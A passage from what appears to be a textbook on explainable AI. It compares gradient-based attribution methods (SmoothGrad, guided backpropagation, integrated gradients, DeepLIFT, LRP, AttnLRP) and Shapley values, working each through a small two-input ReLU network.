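In the two-input network, averaging gives a nonzero attribution at (1, 0.5), but its size depends on σ. The inputs sum to 1.5, so the gradient at that point is (0, 0). A noisy copy has the gradient (1, 1) if its sum falls below 1 and (0, 0) otherwise, so the average gradient for each input is the probability that the sum falls below 1. This is about 0.0002 with σ = 0.1 and about 0.04 with σ = 0.2. Both settings are within the recommended range if the inputs run from 0 to 1, but the second attribution is nearly 200 times the first.

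Sarpong and Commey show that the average of signed gradients is the exact gradient of the model's average output under the same noise, so SmoothGrad explains a blurred version of the model. Averaging absolute values instead does not give the blurred model's gradient. If the derivative with respect to a pixel is 1 for half of the noisy copies and -1 for the rest, the blurred model is flat in that direction and the signed average is zero, but the absolute average is 1, so the pixel looks important.

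Later work has found further problems with SmoothGrad. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) cites evidence that the maps can change drastically with the noise level. *AdaptGrad* (2024) observes that some noisy copies contain values no real image can have, such as pixels brighter than white. It treats the effect of these copies as noise that SmoothGrad introduces, and puts its share as high as 12.6%.

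The graininess may not be noise. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that it reflects how the network works. ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels, so an accurate map of them will be grainy. To test this, they trained networks identical except for the activation function. They replaced ReLU(z) with softplus, (1/β)·ln(1 + e^(βz)), which has a rounded corner instead of a sharp one and approaches ReLU as β grows. They stopped training at a set accuracy to keep the comparison fair.

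They measured graininess by the average spatial frequency of a map, which is higher for fine speckle than for broad patches. As β grew and the corner sharpened, the maps became grainier on Fashion-MNIST, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They used the change in frequency between each explanation method and the plain gradient as a rough indicator of how far the method had departed from the model. The table gives averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000.

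| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette network with ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Imagenette network with softplus, β = 0.9 | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| Vision transformer on ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

The plain gradient of the softplus network was smoother than SmoothGrad's map of the ReLU network, and it did not depart from the model being explained. A change of zero in graininess is weaker evidence than it looks, since two equally grainy maps can highlight different pixels. The softplus approach also requires training a new network, so it can't explain an existing one.

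### Changing the backward pass

Another way to get cleaner pictures is to alter backpropagation itself. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see what pattern in an image had activated a particular unit. Their DeconvNet keeps one activation in a layer, sets the others to zero and works back towards the pixels. At each layer it does three things:

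1. It reverses max-pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest activation in each small area. During the forward pass the method records where each maximum was, in so-called switches, and it now puts the signal back in those places.
2. It applies a ReLU to the signal, which removes negative values.
3. It applies the layer's filters flipped vertically and horizontally.

The pictures suggested that units in the second layer responded to corners and edges, those in the fourth to things like dogs' faces, and those in the fifth to whole objects. One feature map in the fifth layer responded to grass in the background of images that otherwise had little in common. The pictures also exposed flaws in the first two layers of AlexNet. Shrinking the filters from 11 to 7 pixels and moving them in smaller steps improved its accuracy.

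Simonyan and colleagues noticed that DeconvNet is almost identical to computing a gradient. Both DeconvNet and backpropagation use flipped filters and switches, and they differ only at the ReLU. Backpropagation blocks the signal if the unit was off in the forward pass, whereas DeconvNet blocks it if the signal is negative. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which blocks the signal in either case. Their network had no max-pooling and therefore no switches, and DeconvNet worked poorly on it. Guided backpropagation gave sharp pictures with or without pooling.

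| Method | Signal passes back through a ReLU if | Result at (0.3, 0.2) | Result at (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | the unit was active | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| DeconvNet | the signal is positive | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | the unit was active and the signal is positive | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

On the two-input network, both modified methods return zero for every input. The hidden unit has an output weight of -1, so the signal propagated back to it is always negative, and the modified rules discard negative signals. They therefore miss that the inputs raise the output by suppressing a unit that lowers it. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists this failure to capture negative influence as a clear drawback.

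Guided backpropagation can also give different maps for networks with identical outputs, because its result depends on how the network is built. For inputs of zero or more, ReLU(x1 + x2) - ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1) computes the same function as the earlier two-input network. At (1, 0.5), both hidden units in this new version are active, and they receive backpropagated signals of 1 and -1. The plain gradient adds their effects and is (0, 0) again, but guided backpropagation drops the negative signal and gives (1, 1).

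Saliency maps can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. They proved that with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class is being explained. The plain gradient gives random noise, as one would hope for a network with random weights.

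In the proof, the filters that are active on a small patch of the image all have a positive dot product with it and are otherwise random, so on average they point in the patch's direction. A plain gradient multiplies each active filter by an output weight. Random output weights are as often negative as positive, so the patch's direction cancels out. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive output weights, so the patch's direction accumulates while everything else averages out, which leaves the patch. Repeating this for every patch reproduces the whole image.

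DeconvNet produces noise in this simple network because it ignores which filters were active. Adding max-pooling restores that information through the switches, and DeconvNet then recovers the image too. Small filters also help recovery. Around a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough for a good result. A fully connected network, where every unit takes the entire image as input, recovered a 64-by-64-pixel image less well with 70,000 hidden units than the convolutional network did with 64 filters.

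For trained weights, which aren't random, Nie and colleagues offer an approximate argument backed by experiments. Trained filters don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges, so guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image. Which part it recovers hardly depends on the class. Using 10,000 ImageNet images and VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, they compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes. The plain gradient's maps differed far more than those of DeconvNet or guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda almost invisibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient's map changed a great deal, but the other two stayed almost the same.

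*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) extends the analysis to related rules and finds that their maps align with the input image in both random and trained networks. A later chapter covers tests that detect this problem by randomising a network's weights.

All this counts heavily against DeconvNet and guided backpropagation as explanations of a class score. It is less damaging to Zeiler and Fergus's aim, which was to show what parts of an image activate a single unit. They also checked some of their visualizations by covering parts of the image with a grey square, and the feature map's activity dropped sharply when the square hid the structure shown in the visualization.

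### Adding one function to every logit

The plain gradient is faithful to the function that the network computes, but for a classifier it is not entirely clear which function that should be. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, as the Fashion-MNIST templates in the previous chapter showed. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that one can therefore add any function g(x) to every logit without changing the predictions. But this changes the gradient of every logit by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

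Suppose a two-class classifier uses the two-input network's output as its first logit and a constant 0 as its second. At (0.3, 0.2) the logits are 0.5 and 0, so the first class has a probability of 0.62, and the gradient of its logit is (1, 1). Adding 10·x1 to both logits makes them 3.5 and 3. The probability is still 0.62, but the gradient is now (11, 1), as if x1 mattered eleven times as much as x2. Adding -x1 - x2 to both logits instead would make the gradient (0, 0) and the map blank.

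One response is to use the gradient of the probability. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work through the algebra. The gradient of a class's probability p is

p × (gradient of its logit - average gradient of all logits),

where the average weights each class by its probability. An added function appears in both terms and cancels. In the example, the gradient of the probability is about (0.235, 0.235) before and after the change.

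Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits because a class's probability can rise only because other classes' scores fall. Lerma and Lucas reply, in effect, that lowering other classes' scores is part of what a classifier does, since the training loss depends on the probabilities. But as p approaches 1, the two terms in the bracket become equal and the gradient vanishes, so they still recommend logits for methods that vanishing gradients would harm. Using the difference between two logits avoids both problems, but it explains only why the model scored one class higher than one other class.

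The argument shows that logit gradients could be arbitrary, but in ordinary networks they aren't, since they tend to highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that logits also contain an implicit model of the images. Treating e to the power of a logit as proportional to the joint probability of an image and a class gives the softmax formula. The logit's gradient then points in the direction that would make the image more typical of the class. On this reading, a map highlights the pixels that affect how much the picture looks like a typical boat, which are not necessarily the ones that make the classifier choose "boat" over "ship".

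They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One network was trained with an extra term that pushed its implicit image model towards the real distribution of images, a technique called score-matching. Another had a term that pushed the model away from that distribution, and a third had a penalty on large input gradients. To judge each implicit model, they generated images by starting from random inputs and following the gradient of a class's logit, then tested how well an independent classifier recognised the images.

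| Network | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Pushed towards the image distribution | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Pushed away from it | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The quality of the maps followed a similar pattern. Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels that each map ranked as least important with the image's average colour and measured how well the classifier still performed. Maps from the networks trained with score-matching or the gradient penalty did best, and maps from the network they had pushed away from the image distribution did worst. When they used all four sets of maps to choose which pixels to replace for the ordinary network, the maps from the score-matching and gradient-penalty networks worked better than the ordinary network's own. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that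 a logit gradient describes the particular network it came from, but fits the idea that the gradient partly describes the images.

The implicit image model may not be the cause. The gradient penalty doesn't train such a model, yet it produced the most recognisable images, which surprised Srinivas and Fleuret. Smoothness alone might explain the better maps. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers, and recommend one of the two kinds of training to anyone who has to use these gradients.

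### When a gradient is informative

Even probabilities and losses can have misleading gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of adding a tiny, rapid wave to a loss, and the same can be done to any output. Adding 0.001·sin(10,000·x1) to the two-input network's output changes the output by at most 0.001, but changes its derivative with respect to x1 by up to 10 in either direction.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) states this worry as a theorem. It considers a user who knows the general kind of function the model is and its prediction for one input. An explanation is informative if, on a random sample of other inputs, it rules out some pattern of predictions that the user had considered possible. For a linear model, the gradient and one prediction determine the whole function, so the gradient is as informative as it could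 be.

They proved that if all the user knows is that the model is differentiable, the gradient is completely uninformative. For any finite sample of other inputs, one can bend the function in a tiny region around the explained input to produce any gradient, without affecting the predictions on the sample. A limit on the size of the gradient isn't enough to prevent this. There must also be a limit on how fast the gradient changes. (A later chapter takes up what such results imply for attributions in general.)

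The second limit helps because it bounds the error of the linear approximation. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the approximation is wrong by at most β·r²/2 at distance r from the input. With β = 1, the error at a distance of 0.1 is at most 0.005. Without such a β, there is no guaranteed bound on the error at any distance from the input.

The theorem is about tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave its consequences for images to future work. But they note that it matches an observation from computer vision, where ordinary networks often have noisy gradients and networks trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs often have gradients that people can interpret. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) also treats a map's quality as dependent on both how the model was trained and how the map was computed. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025)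 describes an especially clear case, a network whose output can never change by more than its input does. With a suitable training loss, the input gradient of such a network points towards the nearest real example of another class, so following it shows how the input would have to change for the network to give a different answer.

Günther and colleagues offer another method for networks already in use, which is to establish that the gradient is stable around the input. The two-input network's gradient is (0, 0) at (1, 0.5) and everywhere within 0.35 of that point, the distance to the line x1 + x2 = 1. The output is therefore exactly 1 throughout that circle. This doesn't show how much either input contributed to the 1, because that depends on what the output would have been without that input.

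## Attribution measured against a baseline input

A feature with a small gradient can still account for most of an output when measured against a baseline. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. Its gradient is (1.05, 10). But compared with a baseline of investing nothing, putting $100,000 into the first investment accounts for $105,000 of the final capital, while putting $1,000 into the second accounts for only $10,000.

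In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline value. In a neural network, the gradient can change between the baseline and the input, so an attribution method needs a rule for combining the different gradients.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient along a straight line. Let x be the input and x' the baseline. The points between them are x' + α·(x - x'), where α runs from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output changes along this line at the rate

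(x1 - x'1)·∂f/∂x1 + ... + (xd - x'd)·∂f/∂xd.

Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in the output, f(x) - f(x'), as a sum with one term per feature. Each term is that feature's attribution:

IGi = (xi - x'i) × (average of ∂f/∂xi along the line from x' to x).

For the two-input network at (1, 0.5), with the baseline (0, 0), the inputs sum to 1.5α along the line. The gradient is (1, 1) until the sum reaches 1, at α = 2/3, and (0, 0) after that. The average gradient is therefore (0.667, 0.667). Multiplying by the distances from the baseline, 1 and 0.5, gives the attribution (0.667, 0.333), whereas the plain gradient was (0, 0).

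In practice, a computer averages the gradient at evenly spaced points. With 20 points, 13 fall on the sloping part of this network, so the attributions are (0.65, 0.325) and their total is 2.5% too low. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation system needed up to 1,000.

They justified the method with axioms because they could not find an experiment that could distinguish a bad attribution from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test image. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to f(x) - f(x'), which the derivation guarantees. Sensitivity requires that if the input and baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient fails this at (2, 0), where it is zero although x1 alone raised the output from 0 to 1. Implementation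 invariance requires that networks computing the same function get the same attributions. Integrated gradients satisfies it because gradients depend only on the function. Wang and colleagues caution that such axioms are desirable but don't guarantee a useful explanation.

However, the method has exposed faults in networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicted the activity of molecules and noticed that several atoms received identical attributions despite having different neighbours. This happened because the architecture didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

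### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, compares every unit's activation with its activation at the baseline. It needs one forward pass for each of the two inputs and one backward pass. For the two-input network, the steps are:

1. At the baseline, the sum inside the hidden unit is 1 and its activation is 1. At (1, 0.5), they are -0.5 and 0.
2. The sum has changed by -1.5 and the activation by -1. The rescale rule divides the second change by the first, which gives the ReLU a multiplier of 2/3 in place of its slope of 0.
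3. The backward pass multiplies the output weight, the multiplier and each hidden weight: (-1) × 2/3 × (-1) = 2/3 for both inputs.
4. Multiplying by the inputs' distances from the baseline gives (0.667, 0.333).

DeepLIFT agrees with integrated gradients here because the sum inside a first-layer unit changes at a constant rate along a straight line through input space. The unit's average slope is therefore exactly its change in activation divided by its change in sum, which is the ratio DeepLIFT uses. In deeper layers the sums no longer change at a constant rate, so DeepLIFT only approximates integrated gradients. Ancona and colleagues found that the approximation was usually good, especially for simple models.

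DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in attribution. For a single unit ReLU(x - 10) with a baseline of 0, gradient times input jumps from 0 to about 10 as x rises from just below 10 to just above it, although the output barely changes. DeepLIFT gives x an attribution equal to the output, which is still close to 0.

The rescale rule can still hide a feature that matters. For the function min(x1, x2), written as x1 - ReLU(x1 - x2), the rescale rule and integrated gradients both give all the credit to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore proposed a second rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative changes separately and gives each input half the credit. They tested the rules on simulated DNA, using a network trained to detect whether two short patterns were both present. Integrated gradients and the rescale rule sometimes missed one of the patterns, and using RevealCancel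 in the fully connected layer corrected this. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice between the two ways of assigning credit as somewhat subjective. The Shapley value also splits the credit equally, and the SHAP framework in the next chapter includes Deep SHAP, a method that builds on DeepLIFT.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from the output itself and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides their shares among the next layer, and so on down to the input. The shares are called relevance. Under the most common rule, the ε-rule, unit i receives from unit j

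(activation of i × weight from i to j) / (sum inside j + ε) × relevance of j.

The small number ε, which takes the sign of the sum, prevents division by zero. A bias counts as one more contributor to the sum and absorbs its share of the relevance. Activation functions pass relevance through unchanged.

At (0.3, 0.2), the two-input network's output of 0.5 is the sum of the output bias, 1, and the hidden unit's contribution, -0.5, which is that unit's relevance. The sum inside the unit is 0.5, including -0.3 from x1 and -0.2 from x2. The relevance of x1 is therefore (-0.3/0.5) × (-0.5) = 0.3, and that of x2 is (-0.2/0.5) × (-0.5) = 0.2. At (1, 0.5), the hidden unit outputs 0, so the output bias gets all the relevance and the inputs get (0, 0).

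Both results equal gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues proved that the ε-rule always gives gradient times input if ReLU is the only activation function. This version of LRP therefore does not solve the problem of flat regions, although Sundararajan and colleagues group LRP with DeepLIFT as a remedy for it. Other versions differ from gradient times input. One common rule counts only positive contributions, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that it is the same as a separately invented method called Excitation Backprop.

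### When the methods agree

The table lists the main cases in which these methods must give the same numbers, ignoring ε. The first two come from Ancona and colleagues. The third follows because a ReLU network without biases has a constant gradient along the line from zero to the input.

| Network | Baseline | Methods that agree |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU only | none needed | LRP (ε-rule), gradient times input |
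| No biases, and activation functions with value 0 at 0, such as tanh | zero | LRP (ε-rule), DeepLIFT |
| ReLU only, no biases | zero | all four methods |
| One hidden layer and a linear output | any | DeepLIFT (rescale rule), integrated gradients |

The ε-rule works poorly with some activation functions because it effectively replaces a unit's slope with its activation divided by its summed input. The S-shaped sigmoid function equals 0.5 at 0, so a summed input of 0.01 gives a ratio of about 50, although the function's slope never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues observed that relevance then concentrates on a few features.

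Outside these cases, rules that work layer by layer can give different answers for networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed a pair of such networks:

first network = ReLU(ReLU(x1) - 1 - ReLU(x2))

second network = ReLU(ReLU(x1 - 1) - ReLU(x2)).

At the input (3, 1) both output 1, and at the baseline (0, 0) both output 0.

| Method | First network | Second network |
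|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, -0.5) | (1.5, -0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | (1.5, -0.5) | (2, -1) |
| LRP, biases absorb relevance | (3, -1) | (3, -1) |
| LRP, biases receive nothing | (1.5, -0.5) | (2, -1) |

The first network subtracts 1 in the final unit, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions of both inputs there. The second subtracts 1 in a unit whose only input is x1, which lowers the contribution of x1 from 3 to 2 and doesn't change that of x2. Whether LRP has the same problem here depends on how it treats biases, which a finished heatmap doesn't show.

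### What the baseline decides

Even a method that satisfies all the axioms gives different answers for different baselines. These are the integrated gradients of the two-input network at (1, 0.5):

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0.667, 0.333) |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) |

In the second row, x2 equals its baseline value, so its distance is zero and it can't receive any credit. The same happens to every black pixel when the baseline is a black image. If a classifier recognises a penguin partly by its black back, integrated gradients with a black baseline will give the back no credit. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, lists this as one of the method's main deficiencies.

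Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, showed how easily a baseline can produce unreliable attributions. They trained a network on MNIST handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first-layer biases to compensate, which left the weights, outputs and gradients unchanged. The maps from gradient saliency and guided backpropagation stayed the same, while those from gradient times input and LRP changed. Integrated gradients gave different maps with a baseline of zeros, but the same maps when the baseline was the darkest pixel value.

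In the two-input network, for example, the same shift turns the input (1, 0.5) into (0, -0.5), and the point (0, 0) now represents what used to be (1, 1). Integrated gradients with a zero baseline therefore gives (0, 0), as in the last row of the table. Moving the baseline to (-1, -1) restores the original attributions, (0.667, 0.333).

Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard pattern to every image, again adjusting the biases to compensate. The checkerboard appeared in the attributions from integrated gradients with either baseline. Only PatternAttribution, which estimates its reference point from how the data vary, was unaffected. They also designed a shift that made gradient times input show a picture they had chosen, a hand-drawn cat.

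These results show that what a zero baseline means depends on how the data was prepared. Someone who receives a model without knowing how its developers prepared the data could choose a misleading baseline without noticing. The results don't reveal an error in the formula for integrated gradients, because shifting the baseline along with the images would have left every attribution unchanged.

Advice on choosing a baseline is mostly informal. Sundararajan and colleagues say it should produce an output near zero and contain no signal. An output near zero isn't enough, since a photograph of a microscope with a tiny adversarial change can also score zero for "elephant", and its features would then distort the explanation. They suggest a black or noise image for photographs and vectors of zeros for words. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend asking what one wants to measure differences against.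 For DNA, they used the average frequency of each letter, or several shuffled copies of the sequence. Sarpong and Commey also list blurred images and paraphrased sentences.

Another option, expected gradients, averages attributions over many baselines drawn from the data. If the data consisted of (0, 0) and (0, 0.5) in equal numbers, the two-input network's attribution would be (0.583, 0.167). These numbers sum to 0.75, the difference between the output of 1 and the average baseline output of 0.25. A black pixel can receive credit because some baselines are brighter there. But the explanation now depends on the choice of dataset.

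### Other paths, and the axioms again

The straight-line path from the baseline to the input is also a choice. Suppose the two-input network's inputs change one at a time instead. If x1 changes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 by itself, so the attribution is (1, 0). If x2 changes first, it raises the output to 0.5 and x1 adds the rest, so the attribution is (0.5, 0.5). Both paths satisfy completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance.

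Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats symmetric features equally, meaning those that can be swapped without changing the function. Later work found other paths that satisfy this symmetry axiom. They are straight whenever two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, which is the only case the axiom covers, and bend otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repair the argument by adding affine scale invariance. This axiom requires attributions to stay the same when, for example, one converts a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjusts the model and baseline to match. Among methods that follow a single path on which no feature reverses direction, only integrated gradients satisfies both axioms.

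Another of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's characterisations uses proportionality instead of assuming a path. Proportionality is an axiom from economics, where an equivalent of integrated gradients had long been used to divide the costs of shared projects. Under this axiom, if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each input's attribution must be proportional to its value, just as investors in a common fund might share the returns in proportion to what they put in. The two-input network is such a function, so its attributions at (1, 0.5) must be in a ratio of 2 to 1, and completeness then leaves (0.667, 0.333) as the only possible answer. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the axiom seems more natural for investments than for machine learning.

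They make a more intuitive case with the function x1^100·x2 at (2, 2), where the Shapley value gives each input half the credit. Integrated gradients gives x1 a share of 100/101, because x1 accounts for 100 of the 101 factors. Even so, they think it unlikely that there is a single best attribution method, and suggest treating the axioms as a guide to when integrated gradients is suitable. (A later chapter covers a theorem on how little any complete and linear method can guarantee about a model's behaviour.)

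Other methods change the path for practical reasons. Points on a straight line from black to a photograph are dimmed copies of the photograph, and the gradients there can be noisy. Guided integrated gradients adapts its path to avoid accumulating that noise, while Blur IG starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. Proposals from 2026 include *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, which builds up the image from coarse structure to fine detail, and *FRInGe*, which takes its path from a geometry of probability distributions. A method with a curved path gives up at least one of the axioms that single out the straight line, so it has to be justified by experiments.

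### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, split their input into tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image. An attention layer gives each token a weighted average of vectors, called values, from itself and the other tokens. Softmax computes the weights from products of queries and keys. These attention weights look like a ready-made attribution, and attention rollout multiplies them across layers to trace them back to the input. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) explains that rollout also adds an identity matrix at each layer to account for the connections that carry a token's vector forward unchanged.

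Rollout leaves out most of the network, including the values and the feed-forward layers. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) also point out in *AttnLRP* that it gives the same map for every output. They found that SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did not overcome gradient noise in large transformers.

Layer-by-layer rules such as DeepLIFT have trouble when a network multiplies one activation by another, as attention does. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x1 - 1)·ReLU(x2). At (2, 1), with a zero baseline, the output rises from 0 to 1, but DeepLIFT assigns 1 to each input, so the total is twice what it should be. Integrated gradients assigns 0.75 to x1 and 0.25 to x2, which add up to 1.

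Two main methods extend LRP to attention. Conservative propagation (CP-LRP) treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values. AttnLRP, by Achtibat and colleagues, splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors, so the attention weights receive half. It then passes that half back through softmax to the queries and keys.

Suppose, for example, that a token attends to two others with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and that their values are the single numbers 2 and 4. The result is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. With a relevance of 2.5, CP-LRP gives the two values 1.5 and 1. AttnLRP gives them 0.75 and 0.5, and gives the same amounts to the two attention weights. For each score z that enters softmax, its rule is

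relevance of z = z × (relevance of its weight - its weight × total relevance of all the weights).

If the scores are 1.10 and 0, the first score's relevance is 1.10 × (0.75 - 0.75 × 1.25), or about -0.21. This is negative because more attention to the first token would pull the average down towards 2. CP-LRP can't show this effect. The second score's relevance is zero, and the rule assigns the remainder to a hidden bias in softmax, which outputs equal weights even when all its inputs are zero.

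Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on vision transformers and on language models including LLaMa 2 and Mixtral 8x7b. They report that it was much more faithful than the alternatives and took about as much computation as one backward pass. AttnLRP also assigns relevance to units inside the model, which they used to find units that mattered when a model completed a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic". By switching off the unit associated with "Arctic" and activating others, they changed the answer to "Desert" or "Candy Store". An intervention like this is stronger evidence than a plausible heatmap, although it tests individual units rather than the scores for the input.

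*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP's equal split breaks implementation invariance. The product x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4) is 24. AttnLRP gives the inputs relevances of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies x1 and x2 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies x2 and x3 first. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each input 8 in both cases. The same problem appeared in the paper's experiments on small image models with a simplified form of attention, where the order of multiplication changed the attributions but not the outputs.

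They also compared both methods with leave-one-out, which removes one token at a time and measures how much the output changes. On a BERT language model they had trained to classify the sentiment of reviews, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out better than AttnLRP. Treating attention weights as constants helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be better in the early ones. AttnLRP did better on tests that insert or delete many tokens in order of importance.

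Leave-one-out is itself a questionable standard. At (1, 0.5), removing x1 from the two-input network lowers the output by 0.5 and removing x2 has no effect, so leave-one-out accounts for only half of the output. It undercounts features that can substitute for one another, which are common in text. The results of You et al. are therefore better evidence that CP-LRP predicts the effect of removing single words than that it is more faithful in general.

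Newer methods haven't settled the matter. *Playing the network backward* describes DAVE, a 2026 method for vision transformers that holds the attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) extends LRP to positional encodings, which represent each token's place in the sequence and which earlier rules had neglected. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which aims to reduce the work of writing rules for each new architecture. It applies LRP to the basic operations that software already records for backpropagation, processing each operation once it has received all the relevance from later operations.

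Published LRP results may not be comparable, because the name covers different versions of the method. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions for transformers applied LRP's rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward blocks. Two papers can therefore report different LRP maps for the same model and sentence.

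## Shapley values and the SHAP framework

Leave-one-out, the test from the previous chapter that removes one part of the input at a time, is usually called occlusion when the input is an image. It needs no gradients, so it also works for models that have none, such as decision trees. But it does need a baseline to replace whatever it removes.

### From occlusion to the Shapley value

On the two-input network at (1, 0.5), with the baseline (0, 0), occlusion gives the attribution (0.5, 0). The second input gets no credit, although it alone would have raised the output to 0.5. At (1, 1) occlusion does worse and gives (0, 0), because either input alone is enough to produce the output of 1, so removing the other has no effect. Occlusion misses shared credit because it removes each input only while all the others are present.

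The Shapley value also accounts for what an input adds when others are absent. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953, in game theory, as a way to divide the payoff of a joint effort among the players. The players arrive one at a time, and each gets credit for how much its arrival raises the payoff. This amount depends on the order of arrival, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. In the two-input network, the players are the inputs, and an input arrives when it switches from its baseline value to its actual value.

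| Order of arrival | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 1 | 0 |
| x2, then x1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In general, let v(S) be the payoff when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i, out of d features, is

φi = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|!·(d - |S| - 1)!/d!] × [v(S and i) - v(S)].

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three features, i arrives first in a third of the orders, last in another third, and after one particular feature but before the other in a sixth. Occlusion uses only the orders in which i arrives last. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) that leave-one-out values can't be Shapley values except in a degenerate case.

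There are now four attributions for the same output of the same network:

| Method | Quantity it uses | Attribution at (1, 0.5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | slope at the input | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Occlusion | last arrival only | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | average slope on a straight line from the baseline | (0.667, 0.333) | 1 |
| Shapley value | arrivals averaged over all orders | (0.75, 0.25) | 1 |

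In the input space, the baseline and the input are opposite corners of a rectangle. The gradient depends only on the area immediately around the input, where the function is flat. Occlusion compares the input's corner with the two neighbouring corners, the Shapley value uses all four edges, and integrated gradients follows the diagonal. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show that Shapley values approach integrated gradients if one cuts every input into many small steps and treats each step as a separate player. The orders of arrival then become zigzag paths concentrated around the diagonal. Cutting each input of the two-input network into three steps changes the attributions from (0.75, 0.25) to (0.675, 0.325).

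The two methods also run the model on different inputs. For a photograph with a black baseline, integrated gradients uses dimmed copies of the photograph. The Shapley value uses images that mix original and black pixels, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider less realistic.

### LIME and the additive explanation model

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, is the best-known application of this idea to machine learning. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the observation that an explanation of a complex model is itself a simpler model. Theirs has the form

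g(z) = φ0 + φ1·z1 + ... + φM·zM,

where zi is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Each φi is an attribution and φ0 is the output with everything absent. The M features can be groups, such as patches of an image, so M may be much smaller than the number of pixels.

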